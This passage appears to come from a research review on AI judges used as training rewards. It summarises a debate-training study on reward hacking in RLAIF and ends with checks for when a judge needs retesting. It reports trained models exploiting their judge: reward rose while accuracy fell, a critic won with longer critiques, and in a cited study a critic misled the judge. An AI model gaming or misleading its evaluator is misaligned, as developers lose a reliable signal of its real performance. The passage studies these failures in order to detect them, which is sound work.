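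Another run used only problems that the model usually failed. The judge's confidence that an answer was correct averaged 28%, but only 17% of the answers were right. The researchers attribute the gap to the correction, which they had fitted on problems of mixed difficulty, so calibration can fail under training even if the model hasn't learned to fool the judge. They ran each experiment once.

### Debate as a training signal

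Debate began as a proposal for training models, but most experiments have tested it on models that had no such training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early exception. In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team tested whether a critic can stop a model from exploiting its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge's verdicts supply the reward.)

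The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. In the baseline, it read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, it also read a short critique. A single stronger model wrote both the solutions and the critiques and was trained in both roles. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If it approved the solution in six of them, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique received 0.25. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

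| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer checker, but the gain was only 2 points. The reported 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is too high, because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. The more important result is that debate's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, while the baseline's fell even though its reward kept rising. Without correct answers to check against, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

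Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with debate. They did not measure calibration, although they could have used the share of the eight verdicts that approved a solution as a confidence score. The reward depends on that share, and the baseline's reward rose while its accuracy fell, so the score probably became too high. We don't know whether debate kept it calibrated.

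Early in training, the critic also often agreed with correct solutions, as instructed, but later it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. An untrained critic's agreement can be good evidence that an answer is correct, so a trial with one may overstate how useful the same critic will be after training.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it won on almost all problems by writing longer critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The team expects players trained by debate to end up exploiting the judge unless something restrains them, and cites a similar experiment in which the critic learned to mislead the judge.

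When the team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, adding a rebuttal from the model that wrote the solution kept both the judge and that model more accurate. Preliminary tests with the normal judge found no such benefit. The finding that rebuttals add little to a single verdict may therefore not hold for a weak judge in training.

A preliminary experiment without a critic tested pairwise rewards, where the judge read two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The team hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot, but the model learned to exploit pairwise judging faster than single-answer judging with the same number of verdicts. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

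Pairwise judging looked much better in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, which involved no training. It achieved 61% of the possible improvement over random choice on 7,000 pairs, compared with 21% for pointwise scores. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and judges differ, but a method that chooses well between existing answers is not necessarily safe to use as a training reward.

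All of the DeepMind results come from maths problems with checkable answers. Debate training is most needed for questions without such answers, where false arguments may be harder for the judge to recognize.

### When to test again

A replacement judge needs its own test, even if it is a newer or larger model. Yang and colleagues compared neighboring versions of two model families on the same items. After correction for 18 tests, only two differences were clear, both between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B. None of the nine tests between successive MiniMax releases found a clear difference. On one dataset, Qwen3 32B was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for Qwen3 1.7B. A judge also needs retesting after a change to the prompt, the advocates or the software that reads the verdicts.

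The most direct check between trials is to label a random sample of approved answers. If the last trial found that 10% of approved answers were wrong and nothing has changed since, a sample of 100 will contain 17 or more wrong answers only about 2% of the time. The sample has to include answers the judge approved with high confidence, because nobody would otherwise recheck those.

Other signs that a judge needs retesting are:

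- its approval rate or average confidence rises, but independent evidence such as test results does not improve
- more of its verdicts change when the order changes, or the share of ties or unreadable verdicts shifts
- its explanations become much shorter (in the DeepMind baseline, they shrank from about 3,000 words to 500)
- a critic that is free to agree does so much less often than in the trial
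- the answers become longer or more alike in style
- the questions become harder or move to a new subject
- a model has trained on its verdicts since the last trial, even if nothing else looks different
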